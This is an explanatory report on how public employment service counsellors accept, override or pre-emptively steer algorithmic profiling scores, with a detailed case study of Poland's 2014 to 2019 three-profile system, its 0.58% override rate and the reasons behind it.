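# How job-centre counsellors use and override algorithmic profiling scores

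## What profiling scores are and what an override rate measures

Public employment services are the government agencies that register unemployed people, help them look for work and place them in publicly funded programmes such as training or subsidised jobs. Many of them use profiling to estimate, early in a spell of unemployment, how hard a person will find it to get work. A profiling score is the number or category that a computer calculates from the jobseeker's data. A counsellor, the employee who meets the jobseeker and decides on or proposes support, usually sees the score and in most countries may depart from it. An override occurs when a counsellor replaces the computer's category or recommendation and the system records the change.

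Profiling dates from the 1990s, when the United States and Australia built the first national systems. In 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income countries, surveyed employment services, and 41 services in 39 countries replied. According to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers* (2026), 78% of these services use profiling tools, and roughly one in six uses a tool with some form of artificial intelligence. Services use profiling mainly to save money, because a service that gives intensive help to everyone spends much of its budget on people who would have found a job anyway.

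### From data to score to category

*Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019) distinguishes three ways that services profile jobseekers. In some countries, including Germany and Switzerland at the time, counsellors judged a jobseeker's prospects themselves, sometimes with assessment tools. Other services apply rules. Poland's system, for example, added up points for personal characteristics and questionnaire answers. Statistical profiling, the type used in Austria, Flanders and Sweden, estimates the weight of each characteristic from past jobseekers' records.

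The most common statistical method is logistic regression. The service takes the files of people who registered some years ago, notes who found work within a set period, and lets a program find the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. For a new jobseeker with characteristics x₁ to xₖ (age, education, months out of work and so on), the program first forms a weighted sum:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

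It then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A sum of zero gives a probability of one half, and each characteristic with a positive weight raises it. Flanders instead uses a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, with more than 400 characteristics as inputs. Desiere and colleagues cite British and Flemish tests in which accuracy hardly depended on the model, and conclude that the quality and type of data matter more than the choice of model.

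The source of the data also matters for anyone studying overrides. Austria's model uses only administrative records, which a counsellor can do little to influence during a conversation. The Dutch tool takes 19 of its 20 items from an online questionnaire. In Australia, staff have asked jobseekers up to 49 questions by telephone or face to face, and the score depends partly on how much a person is willing to disclose about matters such as health or a criminal record. When a score is based on an interview, the way a counsellor asks a question or records an answer can change the score before there is anything to override. In this report, this is called steering of answers.

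Cut-off points then turn the score into a category. In Flanders, the OECD reports, jobseekers with less than a 35% chance of finding work within six months are red, those from 35% up to 50% are orange, those from 50% up to 65% are yellow, and the rest are green; people with too little data for a score are black. Austria's design used two predictions. Jobseekers with a better than 66% chance of three months' unsubsidised work within the first seven months went into the top group, those with less than a 25% chance of six months' such work within two years went into the bottom group, and everyone else went into the middle group. Such cut-offs make small differences look large. Flemish jobseekers at 34.9% and 35.1% have practically the same prospects but different colours, so a counsellor who moves someone across a cut-off that close to their score is hardly contradicting the model.

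A jobseeker's category often determines the timing of meetings. In the Netherlands, Desiere and colleagues report, jobseekers who scored below 50 out of 100 got an early interview, while the others started with digital services and might wait up to six months to see anyone. A category can also give jobseekers access to programmes or oblige them to take part. Under the scheme that the United States began in 1993, states ranked benefit claimants by their risk of using up their entitlement and sent those at highest risk to compulsory re-employment services until the places ran out. A high-risk label can therefore bring help, obligations or both, so it is difficult to say in general whether an override favours the jobseeker.

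### Tools that bind, recommend or inform

Formal discretion is the power that law, guidance or software gives a counsellor to depart from the algorithm's result. How much this power matters depends first on what happens when the counsellor does nothing.

Some tools produce a result that takes effect unless the counsellor deliberately overrides it. Austria's model was to place each jobseeker in a service stream unless the counsellor chose another. Greece's rule-based tool sorts jobseekers into five categories, and counsellors can change the category assigned. The most job-ready people there receive an automatically generated action plan instead of counselling sessions. Counsellors may also have discretion in only one direction. Dutch counsellors could add services for a jobseeker with a good score, but they had to invite one with a poor score.

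Other tools recommend an option, and the counsellor sees the suggestion on screen while making a choice they would have to make anyway. Canada's Service and Outcome Measurement System, an early example that the Canadian service later dropped, estimated how much each type of programme would help a given client. Körtner and Bonoli (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, note that its models often pointed most clients to the same programme, which gives a counsellor good reason to ignore the suggestion. Researchers can count how often counsellors depart from a tool's suggestions by comparing them with the decisions, if the service stores both.

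Tools that only inform show a probability or a risk profile and leave the counsellor to decide what to do. Denmark's tool worked this way. It was voluntary for both jobseekers and counsellors, and it referred nobody to a programme. Counsellors strictly have nothing to override with such a tool, so it is more useful to ask whether they look at the score and whether it changes what they do. Even this can be impossible to find out. An early Swedish tool ran as a separate web application that saved no information, so the Swedish service could not tell which counsellors had consulted it.

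Official descriptions do not always distinguish between these designs. Counsellors may be required to use a tool without being required to follow its result. Desiere and colleagues list the Flemish tool as compulsory for counsellors but also describe it as an aid that should not impose a decision. In Latvia, counsellors had to use the tool, but its result was advisory for the time being.

### Why services keep a counsellor in the decision

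One reason to let counsellors override a score is that the model can be wrong. Desiere and colleagues report that models classified 67% of jobseekers correctly in Flanders, 70% in the Netherlands, between 70% and 86% in Ireland and between 80% and 85% in Austria. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the models predict different things, but they imply that roughly one in seven to one in three results were wrong. A counsellor may also know something that is not in the data, such as a recent illness or a likely job offer. Another reason is legal, because human involvement can determine whether the law treats a decision as automated, a question that Austrian courts had to consider.

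An older reason is the nature of the work. In *Street-level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied officials who deal with the public directly, including teachers, police officers and welfare workers. According to Lipsky, these officials have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions because the situations they meet are too varied for rules to settle in advance. The public expects them to respond to each case, but they have too many people to treat individually, which pushes them towards routines for processing people in bulk.

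Greek counsellors had an average caseload of 665 jobseekers in May 2024. A counsellor who worked 1,600 hours a year and spent all of them meeting clients could give each jobseeker less than two and a half hours a year. A profiling score gives such a counsellor a ready-made routine, but using the right to override it requires time to examine the case.

Körtner and Bonoli recall Lipsky's argument that managers measure performance to gain control, and that staff adapt to whatever the managers measure. In one of his examples, employment offices began to judge staff by their number of placements, and staff turned to the jobseekers who were easiest to place. Counsellors may adapt in the same way if managers measure overrides. Danish counsellors collectively rejected a profiling tool, partly because they disliked having to justify themselves whenever they went against it. Counsellors who must write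 a justification only when they depart from the tool can have full formal discretion and seldom use it.

### What bias would do to overrides

One psychological explanation for how often counsellors override scores is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's result without enough checking. It includes acting on a wrong result and missing a problem because the computer did not flag it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of decisions made with erroneous risk scores, cites earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure may increase this over-reliance, and that people rely less on the machine when they have to answer to others for their decisions. If job-centre counsellors have this bias, they would override wrong scores about as rarely as correct ones, and would make fewer overrides as caseloads rise.

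The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake they would forgive in a human. Counsellors with this tendency would likely override many scores, including correct ones.

Selective adherence means following an algorithm's advice when it fits one's prior view and ignoring it otherwise. It affects which scores counsellors override, but the total number of overrides may be high or low. A counsellor who believes that older jobseekers do not want to work will accept a poor score for a 58-year-old and question a good one. An overall override rate of 5% could consist of 9% in one group of jobseekers and 1% in another, and only a breakdown by group and by direction of change would show this. Such a pattern would not prove prejudice, because the tool may make more mistakes about one group than about another.

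### What the override rate counts

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases in which the algorithm gave a result. The denominator therefore excludes jobseekers in the Flemish black category, who have no score. In Austria's design, a fixed rule moved people under 25 with a low score into the middle group. These moves do not count as overrides because no counsellor decided them.

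A survey that asks counsellors whether they have ever overridden a score measures the share of counsellors who have done so, while the override rate is the share of cases in which a score is overridden. If 100 counsellors handle 500 cases each and every one of them makes a single override, the share of counsellors who have ever overridden a score is 100%, but the override rate is 100 in 50,000, or 0.2%. Readers who see only the first figure may think these counsellors override scores freely, while those who see only the second may think they almost never do.

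A low override rate, such as the 0.58% reported for Poland, can have three explanations. Counsellors may defer to the tool because of automation bias, lack of time or reluctance to explain themselves. They may review each case and agree with the result. Or they may steer the answers beforehand so that the tool produces the category they want, leaving nothing to override. The override log looks the same in all three cases, so researchers need to interview counsellors, observe meetings or compare scores with jobseekers' later outcomes to tell them apart.

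An invented example shows how poorly the override rate can reflect the quality of decisions. A tool sorts jobseekers into high risk and low risk, and misclassifies 250 out of every 1,000. Two counsellors each handle 1,000 cases, 250 of which the tool has misclassified. Because there are only two categories, every override either corrects an error or introduces one.

| Invented case | Overrides | Override rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
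|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor A | 6 | 0.6% | 6 | 0 | 244 |
| Counsellor B | 200 | 20% | 100 | 100 | 250 |

Counsellor B overrides the tool more than thirty times as often as Counsellor A but leaves its error count unchanged. Counsellor A looks passive and does slightly better, but still misses 244 of the 250 errors, so neither counsellor's oversight reduces errors much. B does have real skill at finding doubtful cases. Someone who overrode 200 cases at random would be right only one time in four, correcting 50 errors and adding 150, and would end with 350 errors. B's overrides are right half the time, but with two categories, an override reduces errors on average only if it is right more than half the time.

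Steering can change the number of errors without changing the override rate. If counsellor A had cleared up misunderstandings while the jobseekers were answering, and the tool had therefore misclassified only 100 people, the same six overrides would leave 94 errors at the same rate of 0.6%. Steering based on a mistaken hunch would increase the number of errors, again without changing the rate.

Some errors are also more serious than others, which a count of errors doesn't show. Classing someone as high-risk when they would soon have found work wastes money on unneeded support, while classing someone as low-risk when they need support may leave them without it for months. If B's 100 wrong overrides were all errors of the first kind and the 100 right ones all corrected errors of the second kind, many services would prefer B's record to A's.

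Interpreting an override rate therefore requires knowing the reasons for the overrides and the later outcomes. The reasons show whether a counsellor knew something that the model did not, or merely disliked the result. Outcomes show whether the counsellor was right, though less clearly than in the example. Desiere and colleagues raise this problem when discussing the Swedish service's own comparison of its tool and its counsellors. If either had marked a jobseeker as high risk, and the jobseeker received early help and then found work, nobody could tell whether the assessment had been wrong or the help had worked.

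## Poland: why counsellors changed fewer than one profile in a hundred

From May 2014 to June 2019, about 340 local labour offices in Poland used the same tool to profile the unemployed people on their registers. The offices belong to local government, and the Ministry of Labour and Social Policy had no direct authority over their staff. But it could draft legislation and develop the offices' software, and it built the profiling tool into that software.

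Before the reform, the law defined priority groups by single characteristics such as age or length of unemployment. These groups covered around 90% of the unemployed, so counsellors largely decided for themselves whom to help. The sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018) that policy-makers criticised this as opaque and open to arbitrary decisions, and presented the computer's result as objective and the counsellor's assessment as subjective. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, describes a contradiction in the design, because the ministry wanted more uniform decisions but let counsellors change the computer's result.

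### Twenty-four items and three profiles

The tool scored 24 items. The software filled in eight of them from the office's records: age, sex, education, work experience, language skills, length of unemployment, disability, and any failure to meet the office's requirements, such as a missed appointment. For the other 16, the counsellor interviewed the jobseeker and chose answers from fixed lists, which gave the counsellor plenty of opportunity to influence the score.

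Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, and more points meant a weaker position. The software added up the points on two scales, distance from the labour market and readiness to work, and multiplied the sums by fixed coefficients. It then compared the result with cut-offs and proposed one of three profiles.

Ministry officials and labour-office staff discussed and agreed on the questions and most of the scoring points. A statistician then adjusted the formula so that about 20% of people would fall into profile I, 60% into profile II and 20% into profile III. In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"), found that nobody had estimated jobseekers' actual chances of finding work.

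Polish overrides are harder to judge than those in some other countries because the Polish tool did not predict whether a person would find work within a set period. The Austrian and Flemish models do, so later records can show how often they are wrong. The Polish profiles had no error rate, and a counsellor who disagreed with one had only professional judgement to rely on.

The table below shows how the profiles differed. The early shares of the unemployed come from *Profiling the unemployed* (Niklas). The other figures come from *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* ("Profiling assistance for an unemployed person") (Flaszyńska, 2020), which uses data from the offices' software for all five years.

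| | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Active people | People who need support | People far from the labour market |
| Early share of the unemployed | 2% | 65% | 33% |
| Longest individual action plan | 180 days | 540 days | 720 days |
| Internship referrals, share of all help given | 2.1% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| Start-up grants, share of all help given | 5.0% | 3.2% | Not among the main forms of help |

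People in profile II could use the widest range of services, including training, internships and subsidised jobs, if the office's budget allowed. They also had obligations, and could lose their entitlements if they did not cooperate. People in profile I could use job placement and a few other services, such as grants to start a business. People in profile III could not use any of the regular programmes, only outsourced services and two kinds of optional programme, which offices hardly ever ran. They did not have to look for work, so the profile suited those who had registered only to get free health insurance. It was the worst of the three profiles for someone who wanted a job and needed training to get one.

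It is not entirely clear how many people profile III affected. In early figures it covered a third of the unemployed, but Flaszyńska reports that profile II averaged 80% over the tool's lifetime, which would make profile III considerably smaller.

### How a counsellor changed a profile

Legally, the labour office set the profile, not the computer. The minister's regulation of May 2014, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (2014), required the office to analyse the unemployed person's situation and chances when it did so. In practice, the counsellor completed the questionnaire, the software displayed a profile, and the counsellor could accept it without giving a reason.

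Counsellors had to give a reason only if they wanted to change the profile the software had assigned. When they tried to change it, the software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registers every change of profile. They also had to type a justification, which the software stored with the change and the ministry could inspect.

The ministry's handbook told counsellors they could change a profile if they sensed a mismatch between a jobseeker's attitude and answers. This advice addressed policy-makers' worry, from the start, that people would give false answers to get services they weren't entitled to. It gave less support to a counsellor who believed the jobseeker had answered honestly but the questionnaire had missed something important.

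Jobseekers could not appeal against a profile. Some of those Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed did not know which profile they had, and one did not know that profiles existed, so they could hardly press a counsellor to change the result.

Offices also had other ways to change what a person could receive. Under the minister's regulation, an office could set a new profile during the action plan if the person's circumstances changed and either the office or the jobseeker considered this a good reason. If the plan ended without a job, the office had to review it and set the profile again. These new profiles would presumably count as further profilings, not as overrides. The law also allowed offices, in exceptional cases, to give people in profile I services meant for profile II, so a counsellor could send someone in profile I on a training course without changing the profile.

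### Two figures that seem to disagree

In a 2015 letter to the directors of the labour offices, the ministry reported that counsellors had changed the profile in 0.58% of all profilings, and that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once.

Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, yet 49.3% of counsellors changed at least one. Both figures can be true because each counsellor had many clients, with an average caseload of 234 unemployed people in 2014. If every counsellor had profiled 234 people once, the override rate would mean 1.36 changes per counsellor, or an average of 2.75 among those who made any.

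The two figures also suggest that some counsellors were more willing to override than others. Suppose that every counsellor was equally likely to change any given profile. The chance of changing none in 234 cases would then be:

(1 − 0.0058)²³⁴ ≈ 0.26

In that case, about 74% of counsellors would have made at least one change, but only 49.3% did, so the overrides were probably concentrated among fewer counsellors. This calculation is rough, because uneven caseloads would explain part of the gap, and there would be no gap if counsellors had profiled only about 117 people each. An average that low is unlikely, since the offices had to profile everyone already on the register as well as new arrivals.

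The 99.4% acceptance rate often quoted for Poland adds no evidence, because it is 100% minus the 0.58% of profiles that counsellors changed.

The same researchers later reported a less exact figure, with counsellors correcting fewer than 4% of profiles. The rate may therefore have risen after the early period, but counsellors still left almost all profiles unchanged.

The ministry also looked into why counsellors changed profiles. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) cites a 2014 ministry report titled "Reasons for changing the assistance profile" and three later ministry reports on profiling data from 2015 and 2016. The title suggests that officials did read the justifications, and so that the warning on the screen was not empty. The 0.58% figure doesn't include the reasons for overrides, and it combines moves from profile III to profile II, which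 opened most programmes to a person, with moves in the opposite direction, which closed them.

### How much time counsellors had

Polish counsellors had an average caseload of 234, well below the 665 of Greek counsellors in 2024, but some offices were much worse staffed. The reform also gave counsellors new duties without adding staff. The pressure was greatest at the beginning, when offices had to profile everyone on the register.

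According to ministry data, the average profiling interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or 19.5 seconds for each of the 16 items the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes at most, which leaves no more than 15 seconds per item. In that time, the counsellor had to ask the question, listen to the answer and find the closest match on the item's list of options, which for one item numbered 22. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that counsellors probably did not ask some of the questions directly.

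These figures do not show that interviews became shorter in 2015. Interviews can average 5.2 minutes even if most take under four, as long as a minority take much longer.

One office with staff shortages estimated that interviews took about seven minutes each, or 26 seconds per item, and processed 60 to 70 people a day. The estimate comes from a 2015 report for Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights organisation. The report used statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, who cite the figure, do not say that the daily count is per counsellor, and it may well describe the whole office. A single counsellor could just about have managed that many interviews, which would take seven to just over eight hours.

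### Competing explanations for the low rate

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why counsellors overrode so few results. Counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to contradict it. The article groups the causes into three levels. At the policy level, the ministry's aims were ambiguous and it kept changes under electronic surveillance. At the organisational level, counsellors were influenced by their working conditions and by how managers interpreted the policy for them. At the individual level, counsellors differed in how far they took responsibility for the decision and in their use of workarounds.

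Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) develops this into a general framework in *How Context Matters*, a preprint later published in the *Journal of European Social Policy*. The paper argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on computers, such as automation bias, and neglected the setting in which people work. Using a mixed-methods study of the Polish tool, it identifies four groups of factors that shape oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. In Poland, professionalism would include counsellors' training and independence, and technology would include a screen that shows the result before asking for the counsellor's opinion.

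Both works make a good case that psychology alone cannot explain the Polish figure, but it is much harder to say how much each factor contributed. All offices used the same software with the same warning, so nobody can compare counsellors who saw the warning with those who did not. Caseloads and managers differed between offices, so comparing override rates by office could show how much they mattered.

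#### Lack of time

AlgorithmWatch says counsellors left results unchanged mainly because they lacked time. The interview times support this, but the time needed to type a justification cannot have been the whole problem. If each justification took two minutes, a counsellor who overrode 5.8% of results, ten times the actual rate, would have spent less than half an hour typing about 14 justifications for 234 interviews. The interviews themselves, at 5.2 minutes each, would have taken about 20 hours.

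The time needed to spot a wrong profile was a more serious obstacle. A counsellor with less than 20 seconds per item can rarely ask why a person turned down a job or whether an illness is likely to last, and without asking may have no grounds for an override. The two minutes may still have mattered in individual cases, since they would have made a 5.2-minute interview more than a third longer while other people waited.

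If time was the main constraint, overrides should have become more common as caseloads fell. The OECD reports that caseloads in Polish offices fell as unemployment declined. The later override figure of under 4% is consistent with an increase but too imprecise to confirm one.

#### Fear of inspection

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write that counsellors were reluctant to change profiles partly because they had to justify changes in writing, which took time and which the ministry might check. AlgorithmWatch reports that counsellors also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The ministry could see every change but did not employ the counsellors, while a local manager had direct power over them.

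Almost half of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so fear did not stop them altogether. It may have led them to save overrides for cases that were easy to defend in writing. Those who changed profiles did so two or three times on average, which would fit this explanation, although lack of time would produce the same pattern. Having to answer for decisions can make people rely less on a machine, but Polish counsellors had to explain themselves only when they departed from its result, which gave them a reason to rely on it more.

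#### Agreement with the results

Counsellors may also have left profiles unchanged because they thought them correct. They had entered 16 of the 24 items themselves, so each profile already reflected much of their own view of the person.

Counsellors who reviewed the profiles carefully would probably not have agreed with 994 in 1,000, because statistical tools in other countries were often wrong and Poland's formula was built to produce fixed shares. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later found problems in most of the labour offices it inspected. Unemployed people had trouble understanding some questions, and the suggested answers were open to interpretation, which could lead to the wrong profile.

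Many labour offices also doubted that profiling was useful. Flaszyńska summarises a ministry survey from spring 2016, to which 327 offices replied. Of these, 44.6% said profiling did not enable them to target help for the unemployed better, and another 21.4% found it hard to say whether it was useful. Most (80.1%) wanted changes to the rules. AlgorithmWatch reports that 44% of offices found profiling useless in their daily work. This appears to be the same result, but it is a stronger claim than the one in Flaszyńska's account, which concerned only the targeting of help.

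The survey is only limited evidence of disagreement with individual profiles, because it recorded the views of offices rather than individual counsellors, and many of the complaints were about the law. The list of services attached to each profile was unsuitable according to 87.8% of offices, and 54.1% said the system was too inflexible and sometimes prevented effective help. An office could think that profile III described a person accurately and still object that the person was entitled to almost no help under the law. Counsellors could have used overrides to get round this problem, but they seldom did.

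#### Indifference and routine

For many jobseekers, an override would have changed little. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13 in 100 registered unemployed people received any active support. Moving someone from profile III to profile II allowed them to apply for support, but places were scarce and they usually had little chance of getting one.

Counsellors also had their own reasons to leave people in profile III. They met people in this group as rarely as twice a year, but saw some of those in profile II as often as once a week. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that not having to look after people in profile III was "a big plus", because it left more time for those she could help. Staff believed that most people in the group had registered for the health insurance and did not want help finding work. A counsellor who believed this had no reason to question a profile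 III result, even if the tool had placed someone there by mistake.

Funding rules also gave counsellors little reason to move weaker candidates out of profile III. Offices with better results received extra funds, which they could pay out as staff bonuses, so it made sense to spend the budget on people who were likely to find work anyway. One senior manager called this "picking raisins" and encouraged staff to use the exception for motivated people in profile I, who did not need an override.

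Flaszyńska places more of the responsibility on training and habit. Offices often said they could not help someone because the profile did not allow it, although counsellors assigned the profiles and could change them. In Flaszyńska's view, staff training did not make clear enough that the tool should assist counsellors' judgement rather than replace it, and many offices came to treat profiling as a bureaucratic duty. Flaszyńska also notes that individual counsellors had limited freedom to make their own decisions. If so, a counsellor might have needed a manager's support to override a profile, even though the software allowed it.

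#### Workarounds that the log does not show

Some counsellors obtained the profile they wanted without an override. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska call these practices invisible because the counsellor worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. These workarounds left no entry for the ministry to inspect and required no written justification, so a counsellor who was short of time or afraid of inspection had good reason to prefer them to an override.

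A counsellor who influenced the answers and then accepted the profile had used discretion before the result appeared, which weakens the case that counsellors simply deferred to the algorithm. The log cannot show how many counsellors did this or how often, so it does not follow that the other 99.4% of profiles were the ones counsellors wanted.

The evidence suggests that counsellors rarely changed profiles for several reasons. Lack of time made mistakes hard to find, and having to justify a change discouraged counsellors from recording those they found. They also had little reason to override a profile because doing so was of limited value, and when they did care about the result, steering it was easier. Counsellors probably accepted a good part of the profiles because they had considered them and agreed, but this doesn't explain well why they accepted nearly all of them.

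### Differences between offices

Local offices also used the tool in different ways, which the national rate does not show. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer's result was in effect the final decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. In some cases, staff adjusted the decision to suit the unemployed person's expectations. AlgorithmWatch attributes these differences partly to local office culture and concludes that the system never became the central sorting tool its creators had wanted.

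The ministry, by contrast, claimed in 2015 that the tool's prompts had significantly reduced the variation in criteria and decisions between employees. Both accounts may be right, because uniform questions and cut-offs can make the recorded profiles more alike across the country even if counsellors arrive at the answers in different ways.

In June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that some of the profiling rules were unconstitutional, and a year later Poland abolished the profiles. The questionnaire remained in the software as an optional aid. In January 2020, Flaszyńska asked all 340 offices whether they could still identify people who were far from the labour market, and all 317 that replied said they could. Counsellors now relied on interviews, documents and people's reactions to job offers. Some offices had gone back to sorting people into groups themselves. One used A for the former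 profile I, B and C for profile II, and D for profile III.

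## Poland: how answers were steered before the score was calculated

Polish counsellors changed fewer than one in a hundred profiles after the software had produced them. Their main chance to influence a profile came during each interview, when they chose the answers to 16 of the 24 items the software used to calculate it.

### Open questions with a hidden list of answers

The interview questions sounded open-ended. Jobseekers answered in their own words, and counsellors ticked the closest match on a fixed list. Jobseekers did not see the list, because the ministry advised counsellors to conceal it. They also could not see which answers counsellors ticked, so they could not correct misunderstandings.

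Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe two questions that gave counsellors particular trouble. In one, the counsellor asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work. The 22 options included a lack of education or experience, too much competition, low pay, caring for children, health restrictions, poor job-search skills and "lack of conviction that I need to work". In the other, the counsellor asked what the person was able or ready to do to improve their chances. The options included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, working shifts, going abroad, taking a job without a contract, and "I'm not ready to do anything".

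Few jobseekers would think of every relevant answer without a prompt, and omissions could cost them points. Someone might promise to send out more applications but not mention that they would accept shift work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that jobseekers got the best score for their job search only if they named at least three activities from a list of 11, such as reading adverts online, calling employers or asking friends for help. Someone who did three but mentioned only two would miss the best score unless the counsellor asked for more.

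### What the counsellor decided during the interview

Counsellors decided whether to tell jobseekers that they were being profiled. One jobseeker told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the counsellor simply started asking questions and "just caught me off guard". Jobseekers who do not know that their answers affect which category they are put in have little reason to word them carefully.

Some counsellors read the questions aloud as written, while others put them into everyday language. An experienced counsellor said of the question about improving one's chances, "Here we need to steer [the conversation], because it really is a problem". She meant that people did not understand the question, not that she wanted a particular answer. But a counsellor who explains a question with examples suggests some answers and leaves out others.

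*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) draws on a representative 2019 survey of one randomly chosen counsellor in each of 190 offices. Of these counsellors, 82% reworded questions in at least half of their interviews, and 62% changed the order of the questions that often. All helped jobseekers understand the questions at least sometimes, and 45% always did.

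Counsellors could also skip asking a question if they thought they knew the answer, which was tempting when most interviews lasted only a few minutes. The software required an answer to every item, so they then had to choose one themselves. For example, a counsellor might record low motivation because the person had refused several job offers, although people refuse offers for many reasons. The software already took refusals from the office's records, so this answer would count them twice.

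Counsellors also had to decide how to handle conditional answers. A jobseeker might agree to commute three hours a day or work abroad, but only for good pay. The list of things a person was ready to do had no "it depends" option, so the counsellor had to treat the answer as a yes or a no.

The setting affected what jobseekers disclosed. Counsellors often held the interviews in open-plan or shared offices, although the law required privacy. Jobseekers with an addiction or a criminal record had good reason not to mention it there, and the counsellor then had to guess why they were out of work.

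### A homeless jobseeker

The list of obstacles to work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that jobseekers kept mentioning both, and described three ways of dealing with a homeless person's answer.

Homelessness was not on the list of obstacles, so some counsellors ticked whichever option seemed closest. A counsellor who did this chose "too much competition" if she thought the person's only problem was the lack of an address, because employers did not want to hire people without one. If the problem was personal hygiene, she ticked the option for poor job-search skills and self-presentation. Other counsellors looked for another obstacle that was on the list, and asked whether the person also had health problems or was not convinced of the need to work. A counsellor could also decide that a homeless person belonged in profile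 III and make sure they ended up there, whatever the score.

Counsellors could therefore record the same person as facing strong competition, being in poor health or not wanting a job. A later reader could not tell from any of these entries that the person was homeless. Placing homeless people in profile III also closed the regular programmes to them. If the software proposed a different profile, the counsellor had to record an override or go back and choose answers that produced profile III.

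The ministry could have foreseen the problem from its 2013 test of the questionnaire, when jobseekers named homelessness, criminal records, an unattractive appearance and a lack of connections as obstacles. The final list included none of these. It also had no "other" option, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues suggest this was probably because the software could not have scored one. In their survey, 61% of counsellors said that jobseekers gave answers missing from the list in at least half of their interviews.

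### How much a tick could change

According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, people who scored up to 22 points went into profile I, those with 23 to 59 into profile II, and those with 60 or more into profile III. The highest possible score was 155.

In one question, the counsellor asked whether the person would rather take a job at the minimum wage or stay out of work. Taking the job scored 0, taking it under certain conditions scored 1, and staying out of work scored 7. If a jobseeker says no, unless the job is close to home, the counsellor can reasonably tick the conditional answer, but a counsellor in a hurry may hear only the "no" and tick the answer worth 7. If the person has 55 points from the other 23 items, the total is 56 with the first answer and 62 with the second, so the counsellor's choice places them in profile II or profile III. The same choice determines whether anyone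 with 53 to 58 points from the other items is placed in profile II or III, and whether anyone with 16 to 21 points is placed in profile I or II.

Several such decisions together had a much larger effect. The table shows an invented jobseeker who gives four ambiguous answers, but the options and their points come from the actual questionnaire.

| What the jobseeker says | Lower-scoring option | Points | Higher-scoring option | Points |
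|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered for health insurance, but would also like a job | Registered to get help finding work | 0 | Registered to get health insurance | 4 |
| Has found nothing alone and expects the office to help | Has a chance of finding work with the office's support | 0 | Has no chance, the office should find the work | 7 |
| Would not work for the minimum wage unless the job was nearby | Would take the job under certain conditions | 1 | Would stay out of work | 7 |
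| Has a family to feed, and relatives keep asking about work | Wants to provide for the family | 1 | Other people expect it | 6 |
| Total | | 2 | | 24 |

If four of a jobseeker's answers can add either 2 or 24 points and the other 20 items add 40, the total is either 42 (profile II) or 64 (profile III). If the other items add 10, the total is either 12 (profile I) or 34 (profile II). That 22-point difference cannot move anyone from profile I to profile III, which takes at least 38 points. But nine of the interview questions, all about obstacles, attitudes and job search, could together add 62 points, enough to put a person in profile III before the software counted their age or education.

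The homeless jobseeker's profile could also depend on which answer his counsellor ticked. "Not convinced of the need to take work" scored 8 points, the maximum for any answer. If he had 52 points from the other items, this answer would bring him to 60 and put him in profile III. Any answer worth 7 points or fewer would leave him in profile II.

These sums are approximate, because the software multiplied the points on its two scales by coefficients before applying the cut-offs, and the ministry revised the points and cut-offs over time. Even so, a few ticked answers could still change a profile.

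### Evidence that counsellors aimed for a profile

There is strong evidence that counsellors influenced the answers. They described doing so in interviews, and the 2019 survey measured how often they reworded questions and heard answers that were not on the list. But a counsellor may reword a question just to make it clearer, without aiming for a particular profile.

The evidence that counsellors deliberately worked towards a particular profile is weaker. The clearest case comes from one office, where Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that counsellors had a method of placing homeless people in profile III whatever their score. Niklas reports that staff adjusted profiles to jobseekers' expectations, but doesn't specify whether they did so through the answers or through an override. Nobody counted either practice, so it is reasonable to conclude that some counsellors aimed for a particular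 profile, but not that most did.

Survey answers and the low override rate together offer indirect evidence of steering. When Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked counsellors what they did if a profile seemed wrong, 18% said they always corrected it, 40% mostly did, 9% did so in half of cases, 24% mostly did not and 9% never did. If counsellors corrected even half of the profiles they thought wrong, an override rate below 4% means that they thought fewer than 8% were wrong. That is a surprisingly small share for such a crude tool. It would make sense if counsellors had already steered the answers towards the profile they wanted. But they may also have been easily satisfied, or have overstated in the survey how often they made corrections.

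The shares of unemployed people in the three profiles also differed from the planned 15%, 70% and 15%. At the end of each year from 2015 to 2019, about 2% were in profile I, 63% to 68% in profile II and 29% to 35% in profile III. The data that counsellors entered must have differed from the data behind the formula.

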